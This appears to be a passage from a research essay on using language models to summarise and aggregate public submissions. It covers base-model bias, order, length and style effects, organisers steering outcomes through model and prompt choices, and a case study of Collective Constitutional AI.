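One proposal is to use base models, which have learned to continue text but have not been trained further to behave as assistants. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) argues that a left-leaning bias follows from the goals of that further training. If so, base models should be more moderate. The five base models Rozado tested fit this prediction, showing no clear leaning to the left, but they often failed to answer coherently, and he called these results inconclusive. The same weakness makes base models a poor choice for carefully summarizing 300 opinions. To support the proposal, researchers would have to show that a base model slants mirrored submissions less than its assistant version does, and not merely because it leaves more of them out.

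The argument for training on group approval is stronger. If a draft favours the left, participants on the right should rank it lower, and a more balanced draft should beat it. This can correct a slant only if at least one draft is balanced and the predicted rankings are not slanted. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56% of participants preferred the Habermas Machine's statements to human ones, and that the statements took dissenting views into account. The paper also cites Palomo Hernández, a critic who argues that the choice of what to optimise, the training data and the aggregation method all build in a view of what deliberation is for.

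When a group mostly agrees, its approval of a statement is also poor evidence that the statement is unbiased. *Position* reviews experiments in which people saw a chatbot that agreed with them as unbiased and one that disagreed as biased, although both were equally biased in opposite directions. A left-leaning group could therefore approve a left-leaning statement without noticing its bias. Approval from both sides of a divided group is much stronger evidence, but people may still overlook what a statement leaves out.

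Averaging over several models removes only the slant they do not share. If model *i* has the slant *b* + *e*ᵢ, where *b* is common to all models and *e*ᵢ is that model's own deviation, the average over many models approaches *b* as the deviations cancel out. The questionnaire results suggest that *b* is not zero for models' own opinions. Averaging looks more promising for summaries, because the Gemma and small Qwen models leaned in opposite directions on the same articles. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* cites findings that Chinese models favour centralised government and Western ones liberal-democratic values, so whoever picks the models can still influence the result.

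The models' statements can't be averaged like numbers, so someone has to merge them or select one. If another model does this, its own slant can enter. In the experiment by Huang, Maab and Yamagishi, the largest model of each family compared the family's summaries in pairs to find the fairest. The selected summaries still distorted the sentiment towards the people and organisations in the news. However, each judge saw only summaries from its own family, and models from different developers might have given it a better choice.

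## Can the order, length or style of submissions change the result?

A written submission's position in the prompt, length or style could change how much weight a model gives it, whereas an election counts only voters' choices. With a model, someone who writes 300 words might count for more than someone who makes the same point in 20.

In a prompt without names, only a participant's place in the list identifies her, so anonymity requires that reordering the texts not change the result. In symbols, *F*(*o*₁, …, *o*ₙ) = *F*(*o*π(1), …, *o*π(n)) for every reordering π of the submissions *o*, where *F* is the result.

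A model can give a text more weight for its length or style and still satisfy anonymity, because the result stays the same if two people swap texts. To rule this out, a group must also require equal weight, meaning that people who hold the same view for the same reasons have the same influence, however they word it. Ballots meet this requirement automatically because voters don't put their views in their own words.

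Both problems can occur when a system merges texts in one prompt. For example, *Generative Social Choice* (2025) describes a prompt for writing a group's consensus statement. The prompt lists the information about every member and then asks for a short opinion with a single clear stance.

### Measuring one submission's influence

The simplest test for an order effect is to shuffle the submissions and compare the results. The test needs a baseline, because a model's outputs also vary between identical runs. In *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, 20.4% of Claude's choices changed when Du sent the same prompt twice, so a shuffle that changed 22% of them would be weak evidence of an order effect. To find out who benefits from the order, researchers can also record how well the result covers each submission at each position in the list.

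Another test removes one submission at a time and measures how much the result changes. This underestimates the influence of people who agree with each other. In the earlier example, five people pointed out that a normal dose of medicine can harm people with kidney disease. If a summary mentions this risk whenever at least one person raises it, removing any one of the five changes nothing, so each appears to have no influence.

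The Shapley value, a measure from game theory, avoids this. To compute it, researchers add the submissions one by one in random order, record how much each addition changes the result, and average over many orders. Whichever of the five comes first gets all the credit for the kidney argument, so over many orders each gets a fifth. *Breaking Winner-Takes-All* (2026), a paper on training models to find varied solutions, proves a similar result for identical items whose combined value grows slowly, as log(1 + *cs*) for *s* copies. With five copies and *c* = 1, removing one copy lowers the combined value by 0.18, but each copy's Shapley value is 0.36.

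Shapley values take many model runs to estimate. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) used them to measure how much each of 15 rated examples influenced a model's prediction. With 20 random orders, this took 301 runs per prediction, and it would take 6,001 for 300 submissions. A shortcut that gives the model one example at a time took 16 runs. Its rankings had a median correlation of 0.69 with the full estimates, while two halves of the full estimates had a correlation of 0.73 with each other. But the shortcut cannot detect overlap between submissions, because it never gives the model two of them together.

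Researchers can test whether length or style changes the result by rewriting a submission without changing its claims or reasons, then rerunning the request. A person should check the rewritten text, because a model that lengthens it may add new reasons.

All these tests require a way to score the result, which is difficult when the result is prose. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write policies together on behalf of simulated people. In 1,000 deliberations, the agents always agreed by the earliest possible round, and the simulated people were easily satisfied with the text. The researchers therefore switched to a task in which the agents divided a budget among four priorities, so that more money for one meant less for another.

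The researchers measured influence as 100 minus half the sum of the absolute differences between a person's preferred percentages and the group's. Someone who wanted to split the budget 40-30-20-10 would score 80 if the group gave each priority 25%. The score also depends on how popular the person's preference already was, so they randomly assigned the agents' instructions and speaking order.

### Position in a single prompt

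*Lost in the Middle* (Liu et al., 2023) found that models answered questions best when the relevant information was at the beginning or end of a long input, and worst when it was in the middle. Summarising opinions is a different task, because every opinion is relevant, not just one passage.

Ma (2025), in *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization*, tested whether the order of articles affects a summary of them. Ma assembled 40 sets of three news articles about abortion, one supporting abortion rights, one opposing them and one neutral, all of similar length. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a neutral overview of each set in all six possible orders. Whatever its stance, an article was closer in meaning to the overview when it came first. Its similarity score was 0.02 to 0.04 higher than in second or third place, which did not differ from each other. Position explained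 4% to 7% of the variation in similarity.

The effect did not appear reliably on two other measures, shared wording and whether the article supported the overview's claims. The first article may therefore have shaped the overview's emphasis without getting more of its facts included. The study tested only one model on one topic, with three articles at a time, so it does not show how a model would treat the 150th of 300 comments.

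Blocks of similar submissions may be riskier than a mixed list. In *Understanding Position Bias Effects on Fairness in Social Multi-Document Summarization* (2024), Olabisi and Agrawal had older models summarise tweets by people from different dialect groups. They found no notable position bias in the models' summaries when the tweets were in random order, and none in human summaries. When they grouped the tweets by dialect, the models' summaries could favour whichever group came first, according to Ma. An organiser can create such blocks by accident, for example by pasting in the responses from one town after those from another.

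The DeliberationBank study did not analyze whether the order of opinions affects model-written summaries of public opinion, although *Position* cites it as showing that it does. The study looked at how scores vary with the number of opinions, the topic, the type of question and the size of the model, so it isn't evidence for or against an order effect. The citation looks authoritative because Jiaxin Pei and Alex Pentland worked on both papers, but its source may be the opening pages of the DeliberationBank paper, which mention order bias as a risk of such summaries. The study's main scores could hide an order effect because they are averages over all the opinions in a set. If the opinions at the start gained as much as those in the middle lost, the average would stay the same.

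### Position when a model acts as a judge

Some systems ask a model to choose between drafts, and the order of the drafts can matter too. In *Embrace Divergence for Richer Insights* (2023), GPT-4 compared pairs of summaries and favoured the one presented second, most strongly when the two were close in quality.

Recent models show a small bias in the other direction, toward the answer listed first. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) reports an audit in which each model answered 60 questions 33 times apiece, 21 times with the answers in one order and 12 times with the order reversed. Putting an answer first raised its share by 2.1 percentage points. In 82.7% of cases, a model gave the same answer to a question all 33 times.

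The average understates the effect of order on close questions. The whole effect comes from the 17.3% of cases where the answer changed at least once, and in those it averages about 12 points. An organiser who has a model choose between two almost equally good drafts is more likely to face such a case.

### Position in a discussion

When agents speak in turn, either early or late speakers can have more influence. Later speakers had more influence in Anthis and colleagues' budget experiment, which covered 5,947 deliberations. *AI Tour Meeting* (2026) tested speaking order with three agents planning a trip together. The researchers ran each of 50 meetings three times at each of three levels of conflict, so that every agent spoke in every position. When the agents wanted similar things, position made no significant difference. When their preferences conflicted, groups accepted more proposals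 from the second and third speakers than from the first.

*When Order Matters* (2026) found that the first speaker had the most influence on the final majority answer in debates about benchmark questions. Accuracy was 68.8% when the strongest model spoke before two weaker ones and 66.4% when it spoke after them.

The tasks may explain the difference. On a question with a correct answer, the first answer can persuade everyone who follows. When people want different things, a later speaker knows what the others want and can propose a compromise that suits her. In the budget experiment, a separate model also revised the draft after each speaker, so it wrote the final draft right after reading the last speaker's message.

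These results matter for an organiser who has a model update a draft each time a new submission arrives. They do not carry over to a prompt that contains only finished submissions, because the writers cannot respond to each other.

### More words or more reasons?

In the budget experiment, each simulated person told her agent how long its messages should be, from about 5 to 100 words. Agents with longer messages had more influence (*p* < 0.001). This result is unlikely to be due to chance, but with almost 6,000 deliberations, even a very small effect could be statistically significant. The experiment also does not separate the effect of length from that of content, since 100 words can include reasons and details that do not fit into five.

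Agents that stated their person's preferred percentages also had more influence than those that did not. This advantage is easier to defend than one that comes from length alone, because a specific figure is useful information in a discussion about dividing a budget.

Length and content are closely linked in survey answers. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) compared human and model-written answers to a question about how drone operators should handle people's data. The typical model-written answer had 31 words and four themes, while the typical human answer had 12 words and one theme. If a summary covered the model-written answers more fully, the reason might be their additional themes rather than their length. *DOCKET* compared human and model-written comments and had to check for a similar problem, because a longer comment contains more claims and is therefore more likely to match another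 comment on at least one.

In studies of model judges, longer texts do not always do better. In *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2025), models judged debates with answers of 30 to 300 words. Most were least likely to make a confident mistake when the answers had 90 to 120 words. With longer answers, such mistakes became more common for Mistral 7B but stayed fairly rare for Phi-4 14B. In *Embrace Divergence for Richer Insights*, GPT-4 gave shorter summaries higher grades when it graded them one at a time, even for coverage, where the researchers had expected it to prefer longer ones.

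A model can learn to favour length even if the people who rated its training data did not. *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks* (2026) describes an experiment with three models, each trained on human ratings of a different aspect of responses. All three came to favour longer responses. In one version of the experiment, their shared shift correlated at 0.53 with the difference in length between responses, although the ratings used to train the most central model correlated with it at only 0.02.

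An organiser should distinguish extra reasons from extra words. If someone gives three reasons for a norm, all three belong in a list of arguments, but she still counts as one supporter. If she gives the same reason three times, it belongs in the list once.

#### Repetition

*Same Contacts, Different Rooms* (2026) shows how models respond when several statements take the same side. The table gives the shift in a small model's position, in log-odds, after it read one, three or six opposing statements. A shift of 1 turns a 50% chance into 73%, and a shift of 2.2 turns it into 90%.

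| Model | One statement | Three statements | Six statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.2 3B | 4.6 | 8.6 | 12.4 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 1.7 | 6.5 | 8.7 |
| Phi-4 mini | 0.4 | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 0.0 | 0.2 | −0.2 |

More statements moved most models further, but each additional statement usually had less effect. Six statements moved Granite 2.7 times as far as one did, while Qwen hardly moved after the first. These results measure changes in a model's own position, not in its summary of other people's positions. They still suggest that models differ in how they respond to the number of people, and that few give six opponents six times the weight of one.

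Ten identical letters should count as ten supporters if ten people sent them, but as one if the same person sent them all. The text alone doesn't show which happened, so the organiser needs to know who sent each submission.

### Style

Anthis and colleagues also told each agent how analytical to be, on a scale from personal stories and emotional appeals to structured logical arguments. The setting made no detectable difference to an agent's influence (*p* = 0.568), which is mildly reassuring for people who write from experience. But language models wrote all the messages, so even the emotional ones were probably fluent. The outcome was also a set of percentages, so the study couldn't show whether emotion gets lost in a written summary. That can happen, as when the browsers toned down 56.1% of angry articles.

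Agents had more influence when their instructions made them less cooperative (*p* = 0.007). This result doesn't isolate the effect of confident writing, because an uncooperative agent may also refuse to give up its demands, which changes the content of its messages as well as their tone. To test confidence alone, researchers could add "I'm not sure, but" to some submissions and check whether the summary covers them less.

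Submissions written in formal language may have more influence on the result. When models wrote comments on proposed American regulations for *DOCKET*, their comments agreed most with those of government and industry, which tend to write in the same formal language as the regulations. If models are also better at summarising text in this style, a company's lawyer would have an advantage over a farmer with the same objection. *DOCKET* tested how models write comments, not how they summarise them, so this is a guess.

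The evidence on dialect is limited. Olabisi and Agrawal found that position had no notable effect when tweets were shuffled, but the models may still have represented some dialects better than others. For people who write in a second language, the nearest evidence comes from the European Parliament debates, where models represented speakers of languages other than English less faithfully. *Position* also warns that models trained mainly on English perform worse on deliberation in other languages. But writing English with mistakes is different from writing in Polish. An organiser could correct only the grammar of a sample of submissions and check whether the summary then covers them better.

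Participants can also have a model write for them, which may change the opinions they submit. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, 29.6% of human answers asked for the deletion of personal data, compared with 11.1% of model-written ones. If half the participants had used a model, the share would have fallen to about 20% before anyone summarised the answers. The model-written answers were also more alike, with an average similarity in meaning of 0.535, compared with 0.347 for the human ones. A summariser could mistake this similarity for a consensus among the participants.

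### Unintended advantages and deliberate tactics

Many people who gain influence in these ways are not trying to exploit anything. Someone who writes reports for a living will probably include figures and several reasons out of habit. This inequality is older than language models. *Position* notes that town halls favour people with time, confidence and rhetorical skill, and tend to exclude shift workers and non-native speakers.

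People can also use these features as tactics. In the budget experiment, the simulated people chose their agents' behaviour through instructions, much as a real participant could. Asking for longer messages, less cooperation or specific figures increased their influence. Exaggerating the figures helped too, but less than stating them honestly. Agents that ran on Claude Opus 5 also had more influence than the others, and those that ran on Mistral Large had less. If everyone adopted these tactics, most of the individual advantage would disappear, but the group would have to deal with longer messages from less cooperative agents.

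An organiser usually cannot tell whether someone writes at length out of habit or as a tactic, so it makes more sense to limit the effect of length than to judge people's motives. According to *Position*, the platforms Pol.is and deliberation.io limit how much each user can contribute and verify identities while allowing pseudonyms. These limits restrict repetition but don't address differences in skill. Submissions can also distort the result if they include text addressed to the model.

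### Random order with averaging

Shuffling individual submissions takes almost no effort and breaks up accidental blocks. It gives everyone the same chance of a good position, but if the group publishes only one statement, whoever happened to get a good position still benefits.

Running the request with several random orders reduces the effect of any one order on the result. If the result is a number, such as a predicted level of support, averaging over 16 independent random orders cuts the random error from ordering to a quarter of what it would be with one order, but takes 16 times as many runs. When a model compares two drafts, two runs are enough to put each draft in each position once. With 300 submissions, putting each one in every position once would take 300 runs.

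Prose can't be averaged in this way, just as the statements of several models can't be. A model could merge 16 statements into one, but it would also read them in some order, which could affect the result. *A Systematic Evaluation of Positional Bias in Multi-Video Summarization with MLLMs* (2026) lists other remedies that researchers have tried, including special training and prompts that direct a model's attention. Groups that use either of these still need to test whether order affects the result.

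### Rewriting submissions to a common form

One model could rewrite every submission to the same length and in the same plain style before another combines them. This would remove most differences in fluency and tone, and could help people who find writing difficult.

Rewriting submissions with a model could also remove the personal experience that makes a submission valuable. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that people were more likely to argue from personal experience, while model-written essays used more statistics and logical arguments. It also found that editing by a model removed the first-person voice. If a participant writes that a normal dose put her in hospital, a rewritten version might say that some doses carry risks for certain patients. Readers would still learn about the risk, but not that she had been harmed herself.

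Rewriting every submission to a fixed length creates a new inequality, because a person with five reasons gets no more space than a person with one. Participants could check the rewritten versions of their submissions, but this takes time, and less confident writers may be less likely to object to a fluent text that slightly misses their point.

### Extracting claims before merging

A more thorough remedy is to have a model read each submission separately and list its claims. A program can then count how many people made each claim. *Traceable by Design* (2026) describes a system that extracted traceable evidence from 4,325 responses to a European Union consultation on digital fairness. The study of restaurant reviews, *Small Open-Weight Language Models for Crowd Decision-Making*, likewise separated reading the reviews from combining them.

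If each submission has its own prompt, the order of submissions cannot affect what the model extracts. The program can count each person at most once per claim, so repeating a claim does not raise its count, but a new reason gets its own entry.

Style can still matter during extraction. A model may find a clear claim in a confident submission but miss the same claim in a hesitant one, and then the hesitant person isn't counted as making it. Someone also has to decide when two claims are the same. The list loses the connections between a person's reasons. If a model turns the list into prose, the order of the claims could affect the text, so the organiser should shuffle them or publish the list itself.

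An organiser could test the extraction step with, say, 20 submissions. She could have people write a short and a long version of each with the same claims, and add versions with grammatical mistakes or a more hesitant tone. If the model extracts different claims from versions that should be equivalent, the count still depends on how people write.

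## How far can an organiser steer the result through model, prompt and sampling choices?

Even an organiser who shuffles the submissions and counts claims with a program has to choose a model, write a prompt and decide which draft to publish. She can usually defend each choice, but if she makes these choices after seeing their results, she can steer the outcome, even unintentionally.

The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken described this problem in data analysis in 2013 and called it the "garden of forking paths". A researcher who tests a treatment must decide which patients to exclude, which outcome to measure, and whether to look at men and women separately. Each decision usually has several reasonable options. If she decides after looking at the data, she can probably find a combination that gives the result she hoped for. Gelman and Loken stressed that the problem can arise even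 if she runs only one analysis. She would have chosen a different analysis if the data had looked different, so she had more chances of finding something than are apparent from her report.

An organiser who wants a collective statement on medicine doses faces at least eight such forks:

| Fork | One defensible choice | Another |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | The newest model | The model from last year's consultation |
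| Prompt wording | "Summarise the group's view" | "State what most participants could accept" |
| Grouping of opinions | By town | By position |
| Number of drafts | 1 | 16 |
| Temperature (how much the model's wording varies between runs) | Low, for repeatable results | High, for a wider range of drafts |
| Selection rule | Highest average support | Highest support in the least satisfied group |
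| Human editing | None | Shorten and clarify |
| When to stop | After a fixed number of runs | When a draft reads well |

With only two options for each of eight choices, an organiser has 256 possible procedures, and participants normally see the result of only one. An organiser who privately compares several results has a form of agenda control.

### The arithmetic of trying again

Suppose each run of the model independently has probability *p* of producing the statement the organiser favours. The probability that at least one of *n* runs produces it is then 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* = 0.2 and ten runs, that is 0.89. With the same *p*, an organiser who stops as soon as the statement appears needs five runs on average.

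An organiser can obtain an unlikely statement by trying different settings. Three models, five prompts and four temperatures make 60 combinations. If each has a 0.05 chance of producing the statement the organiser favours, independently of the others, the probability that at least one does is 0.95.

Real runs are rarely independent, because they share the same submissions and often the same model and prompt. For example, an organiser might have four models, one that produces the statement she favours in 80% of its runs and three that never produce it. A single run of a randomly chosen model has a 0.2 chance of producing the statement. If she picks one model at random and runs it ten times, her chance of getting the statement at least once is only about 0.25, because three times out of four she has picked a model that never produces it. If she runs each model once, her chance is 0.8 after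 only four runs.

Because of this correlation, an organiser gains less from rerunning the same request and more from changing the settings. In *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, repeating an identical request changed only 8.0% to 20.4% of choices. Similarly, 60 combinations built from closely related models may offer far fewer than 60 independent chances. If all of them always returned the same statement, the organiser's chance would stay at 0.05.

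### "LLM hacking" in text annotation

Social scientists face the same choices when they use models to label texts. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) repeated 37 labelling tasks with 18 models and at least five prompts per task. They used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, each comparing two groups of texts, such as the hypothesis that British Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. They use "LLM hacking" to mean reaching a wrong conclusion because of how the researcher set up the model. To detect it, they checked whether the difference between the groups was statistically significant with the model's labels but not with human labels, or the reverse.

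A researcher could nearly always get a wrong answer by choosing the right combination of model and prompt. For 94.4% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed no significant difference, at least one combination produced a significant difference. Where the human labels did show a difference, at least one combination missed it for 98.1% of the hypotheses, and at least one reversed its direction for 68.3%. Nearly every hypothesis also had a combination that gave the correct answer.

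Errors were strongly correlated across settings. Using only the seven best models left at least 35 combinations of settings per task, each of which produced a false difference about 27% of the time on average. If their errors had been independent, at least one combination would have produced a false difference for almost every hypothesis. This happened for 69.7% of hypotheses, about what four independent tries would give.

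Honest researchers who chose a reasonable setting at random would also often have reached a wrong conclusion. The risk was about 31% for the best models and 50% for the smallest, and it rose towards 70% when the true result was close to the significance threshold. Careful prompting offered little protection, since the level of detail in the prompt and the use of examples accounted for less than 1% of the variation explained by the study's statistical analysis. But that analysis explained only 15% of the total variation, so a change of prompt can still matter in a particular case.

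A consultation resembles these tests when the vote is close, as in the earlier example with 520 supporters and 480 opponents. But Baumann and colleagues made their tasks easier by removing texts whose human labels conflicted, and an organiser cannot discard submissions that are hard to interpret. On the other hand, the best models in the study, such as GPT-4o, are now old, and larger models made fewer errors, though with diminishing returns.

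There is less evidence on summaries of deliberation. DeliberationBank's scores and the number of themes found in comments on food benefits both varied by model. To measure how far an organiser can steer a norm, researchers would also have to vary the prompt, temperature and selection rule, then check whether the resulting statements recommend the same norm.

### Deliberate selection and choices that nobody records

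Baumann and colleagues define two quantities that separate cheating from bad luck. Feasibility is whether a dishonest researcher could find at least one reasonable setting that leads to a particular wrong conclusion. Risk is the chance that an honest researcher who picks a reasonable setting at random reaches a wrong conclusion.

Many organisers will fall somewhere in between, because they have expectations. One might expect the group to favour general information with a warning. If the first draft matches her expectation, she publishes it. If it doesn't, she rereads her prompt, finds a real ambiguity, corrects it and accepts whatever the second run produces. If each run has an independent 50% chance of giving the expected answer, she publishes that answer 75% of the time, even though she never runs the model more than twice and each correction improves the prompt. She may remember a rejected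 first draft as a test rather than a result.

Outsiders who see only the published statement cannot distinguish an honest organiser who steered the result without noticing from one who deliberately reran the model until it produced a statement she agreed with. A log that automatically saves every run would help the honest organiser notice what she did, but it would not stop a dishonest one from experimenting on another computer first.

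### A worked case: Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that studies how the public can shape AI, asked about 1,000 Americans to help write a constitution, a list of written principles that guides a model's training. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) gives the wording of the request as "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" The Collective Intelligence Project's *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI* calls the result a "collectively-designed constitution". Participants supplied the statements and votes, but the researchers made most of the decisions that turned these into a constitution.

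Saffron Huang and colleagues ran the process and describe it in unusual detail in their 2024 paper. The 1,002 participants used Polis, a platform where people vote on short statements and add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The table lists the main decisions, and the alternatives for the cut-off and the weighting come from the paper.

| Step | What happened | Who decided | What could have gone otherwise |
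|---|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | People unfamiliar with generative AI could not take part | Researchers | Include them and explain more |
| Examples | Participants saw 21 seed statements, seven inspired by Anthropic's own constitution | Researchers | Take the examples from an earlier group of participants |
| Moderation | 275 statements remained | Researchers, using criteria set in advance | Keep more of the statements judged irrelevant |
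| Voting | Agree, disagree or pass | Participants, within a fixed format | Let people say how much each principle matters |
| Scoring | Support across two opinion groups | Researchers, with Polis's standard method | Count overall support |
| Cut-off | Top statements up to 95 distinct ideas | Researchers | Use another threshold, or keep every statement and weight it by support |
| Wording | Similar statements merged and rewritten as instructions | Researchers, by hand | Keep repeated ideas, as Anthropic's constitution did |

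The researchers think the seed statements probably made no significant difference, because 275 statements remained after moderation and only the first few voters were more likely to see the seeds. But in pilots without seeds, participants were often confused and proposed rules outside the project's scope. Even if the seeds received few extra votes, they evidently influenced what people wrote.

Moderation removed about three-quarters of the statements. Most of the criteria, such as removing duplicates and nonsense, are uncontroversial, but irrelevance required more judgement. The researchers removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model could not do so. A model with access to email might be able to, so the statement could stay in a later consultation under the same criterion.

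#### How the votes became a ranking

The researchers ranked the remaining statements by group-aware consensus. Software grouped participants with similar votes, which produced two opinion groups. A statement's score is the estimated share of one group that agrees with it multiplied by the estimated share of the other. This favours statements that both groups like. For example, a statement with 98% agreement in the larger group and 72% in the smaller one scores 0.71. With the published group sizes of 708 and 386 (which add up to more than the reported 1,002 participants), its overall support would be 89%. A statement with 86% agreement in both groups scores 0.74. The cut-off was 0.723, so only the second statement would enter the constitution, even though it has less overall support.

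The number of groups can also change the order. A statement with 80% agreement in the first group and 95% in the second scores 0.76, which beats the 0.74 for a statement with 86% in both. If the software splits the first group in two, and both halves agree with each statement at the same rate as before, the scores become 0.61 and 0.64, so the order reverses even though nobody has changed a vote.

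*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) is only partly right to object that the process involves a kind of majority rule, since one group's strong opposition can keep out a statement that most people support. But a small minority is protected this way only if the software puts its members in a group of their own. Five people with kidney disease, spread across two groups of several hundred, would have almost no effect on the score.

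The researchers chose 95 ideas for the public constitution to match the number of distinct ideas in Anthropic's own, regardless of how many principles the public wanted. They wanted to make the two constitutions comparable and reduce the risk of problems in training. The resulting cut-off was just above the median score of 0.70, so a slightly lower cut-off could have let in many more statements.

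Rewording and merging the principles changed them further. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful", which turns a requirement into a comparison, so a rude response can satisfy it if the alternatives are ruder. Merging duplicates kept an idea from gaining weight just because many people had submitted it. Anthropic's own Standard constitution had no such limit and contained the word "harmless" six times.

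The researchers trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. The model trained on the public constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories tested and performed about equally well on language and maths. This comparison does not show how much the choices within the public process mattered. Testing that would require training models on several versions of the public constitution, with different cut-offs or groupings, and the researchers suggest such sensitivity analyses for future work.

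The anonymised data and the code are also public, so anyone can recompute the scores with another formula. The manual steps are harder to repeat, although the paper gives examples of merged and reworded statements. An organiser who used a language model for the merging and rewording would save time, but she would also have to choose a model, a prompt and a temperature, each of which could change the result.

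### Remedies and their limits

The most direct remedy is to commit to the settings before reading any submissions. Baumann and colleagues recommend publicly registering all models, prompts and sampling settings in advance, then reporting the results from all of them. If an organiser registers a single run, her chance of getting the favoured statement falls from 0.89 with ten tries to 0.2. But registration does not make the chosen setting accurate, and the 31% risk of an honest mistake remains. She could also test prompts on invented opinions that resemble the group's and register whichever one suits her. When she has a good reason to depart from the plan, such as the provider withdrawing the model, she can publish what changed and, if the original procedure still runs, its result.

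A random seed is the number from which a program generates the random choices it uses to sample a model's words. If the group fixes all the other settings first and then takes the seed from a public lottery draw, the organiser cannot keep rerunning the model until she likes the result. This works best with a model that others can run themselves, because commercial services often do not guarantee the same text from the same seed. Even if the result is reproducible, the choice between norms is still partly left to chance if different seeds lead to different norms.

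Reporting results from many settings shows whether the choice of setting mattered. If 55 of 60 settings recommend norm B, readers can be fairly confident that the organiser did not need to search for one that did. If 25 recommend B, 20 recommend A and 15 recommend C, reporting only one result would hide a serious disagreement. The totals still depend on which settings someone judges reasonable to include. Adding 20 paraphrases of a prompt that favours A increases A's share, much as duplicate options can change the winner of an election. The settings may also agree because the models share a bias.

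Human readers can provide a check that does not depend on the models. In Baumann and colleagues' tests, using 100 human-labelled texts alone kept false positives to around 10%, compared with 30% to 40% when researchers mixed human and model labels without a statistical correction. But small samples can miss real differences, and even with 1,000 human labels, the overall risk of a wrong conclusion was about 20%. Corrections that combine both kinds of label can reduce false positives to the intended level, but they raised the rate of missed differences by up to 60 percentage points.

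The organiser can also let the participants choose the rule. Models can help with this, because Du found that when users kept the decision for themselves, models set out the alternatives and asked them to choose. The timing of the choice matters because voters often prefer whichever rule helps their candidate, according to research cited in *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* (Berker, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025).

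Suppose the nine people from the health example vote on which rule to use after seeing the ballots. Plurality gives norm A, instant runoff gives C and Borda gives B, so everyone ranks the rules in the same order as the norms they produce. Whichever of the three rules the group uses for this vote will therefore win it, and the group still needs a rule for choosing the rule. Participants who vote before anyone has seen the ballots are less able to predict which rule will help them, but large factions may still guess correctly.

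### Can a formula choose the rule?

Berker and colleagues propose using the ballots to choose the rule. Their method, Aggregation by Consistency, starts with a list of acceptable rules. It splits the voters into two groups at random, applies each rule to both groups and measures how much the two rankings disagree. It repeats this over many splits and picks the rule with the least average disagreement. They reason that a good rule should give similar results even if the organiser had asked different people.

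The nine people can be split into two groups in 512 ways, few enough to check them all. If a tie counts as half a disagreement, the two groups' Borda rankings disagree on an average of 1.74 of the three pairs of norms, and their plurality rankings on 1.87. The method therefore picks Borda over plurality, and norm B wins. Neither rule is stable here, since two random rankings would disagree on only 1.5 pairs on average. Disagreement is higher than that because, with so few people, extra supporters of A in one group leave too few in the other.

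The method gives clearer answers with more data. Berker and colleagues applied it to 25 American city elections that used instant runoff. In 21 of them, at least one rule gave the same ranking in both halves of the voters in every split tested, but it was not always the same rule. They also tested ways of combining reviewers' scores for 119 proposals to use a telescope. Rankings based on average scores disagreed on 36% of pairs, and those based on each proposal's lowest score disagreed on 44%.

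The telescope results suggest that the method will tend to reject rules based on the lowest score, such as the least-misery rule, because they depend heavily on whether one very unhappy person is in the sample. A group writing norms may want such a rule precisely to protect that person. Consistency alone also doesn't make a rule fair. A rule that always returned the same ranking would be perfectly consistent, so Berker and colleagues exclude such rules by admitting only those that satisfy anonymity and neutrality.

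They also prove that any method of this kind must sometimes penalise an option for gaining support if the method treats voters equally and, when every ballot is reversed, switches to the reverse of the rule it had chosen. This is true even if every rule on the list avoids the problem, because the extra support can cause the method to switch to another rule that ranks the option lower.

Someone must still choose the list of rules, the measure of disagreement and the method itself, so at some point people have to accept a starting procedure without deriving it from another one. Berker and colleagues describe a method that always picks whichever rule ranks a particular option highest. This favours that option even if every rule on the list is neutral. Still, their proposal limits steering if the group fixes the list, measure and method before the vote, because the organiser can no longer pick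 a rule to suit the ballots.

In principle, an organiser could use the same method to choose between prompts. She would repeatedly split the submissions in half, generate a statement from each half, and keep the prompt whose paired statements agreed most. This would favour prompts that produce vague statements, since "participants want safe and useful answers" would probably be generated from both halves whatever people had written.

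### Decisions before and after the prompt

The choices made in a consultation come on top of those the model's developer has already made. Bachmann and colleagues describe a deployed AI system as a function that takes a request and each person's stated preferences and returns an output. They then identify decisions throughout the system's development in which the public could have a say. Developers select training data, combine conflicting labels, choose what the model should optimise and decide when it is good enough to release. After release, someone chooses which sources the system consults and how it handles conflicts between its principles. An organiser inherits most of these decisions when she picks a model, but her group can still make the earliest one, which is whether to use an AI system for the task at all.

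Bachmann and colleagues also ask how much weight each group should have. Patients who could be harmed by wrong dosing advice might deserve more than other users. They argue that a democratic body, such as a deliberative council advised by experts, should settle such questions, so that developers cannot override the public with technical arguments. They suggest setting numerical thresholds with procedures based on the median, which limit the influence of extreme answers. In Collective Constitutional AI, each participant could have said how much support a principle needs, and the median answer could have replaced the 95-idea cut-off.

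Their framework also suggests a simple test. An organiser can run the same request without any submissions and compare the result with the collective statement. If participants prefer the version written without their submissions, the process has made the statement worse. If the two versions are nearly identical, the submissions may have had little influence, or the model may have correctly guessed the group's view without them. Repeating the test with submissions from a very different group would help show which explanation is right.

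Bachmann and colleagues note that Collective Constitutional AI offers no formal guarantees. They suggest treating the choice of a constitution as a multi-winner election, in which voters select a set of principles. Social choice theorists have defined precise standards for how well such a set represents the voters, and an organiser could commit to one of these before collecting votes.

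## Can a set of model-written statements be guaranteed to represent people proportionally?

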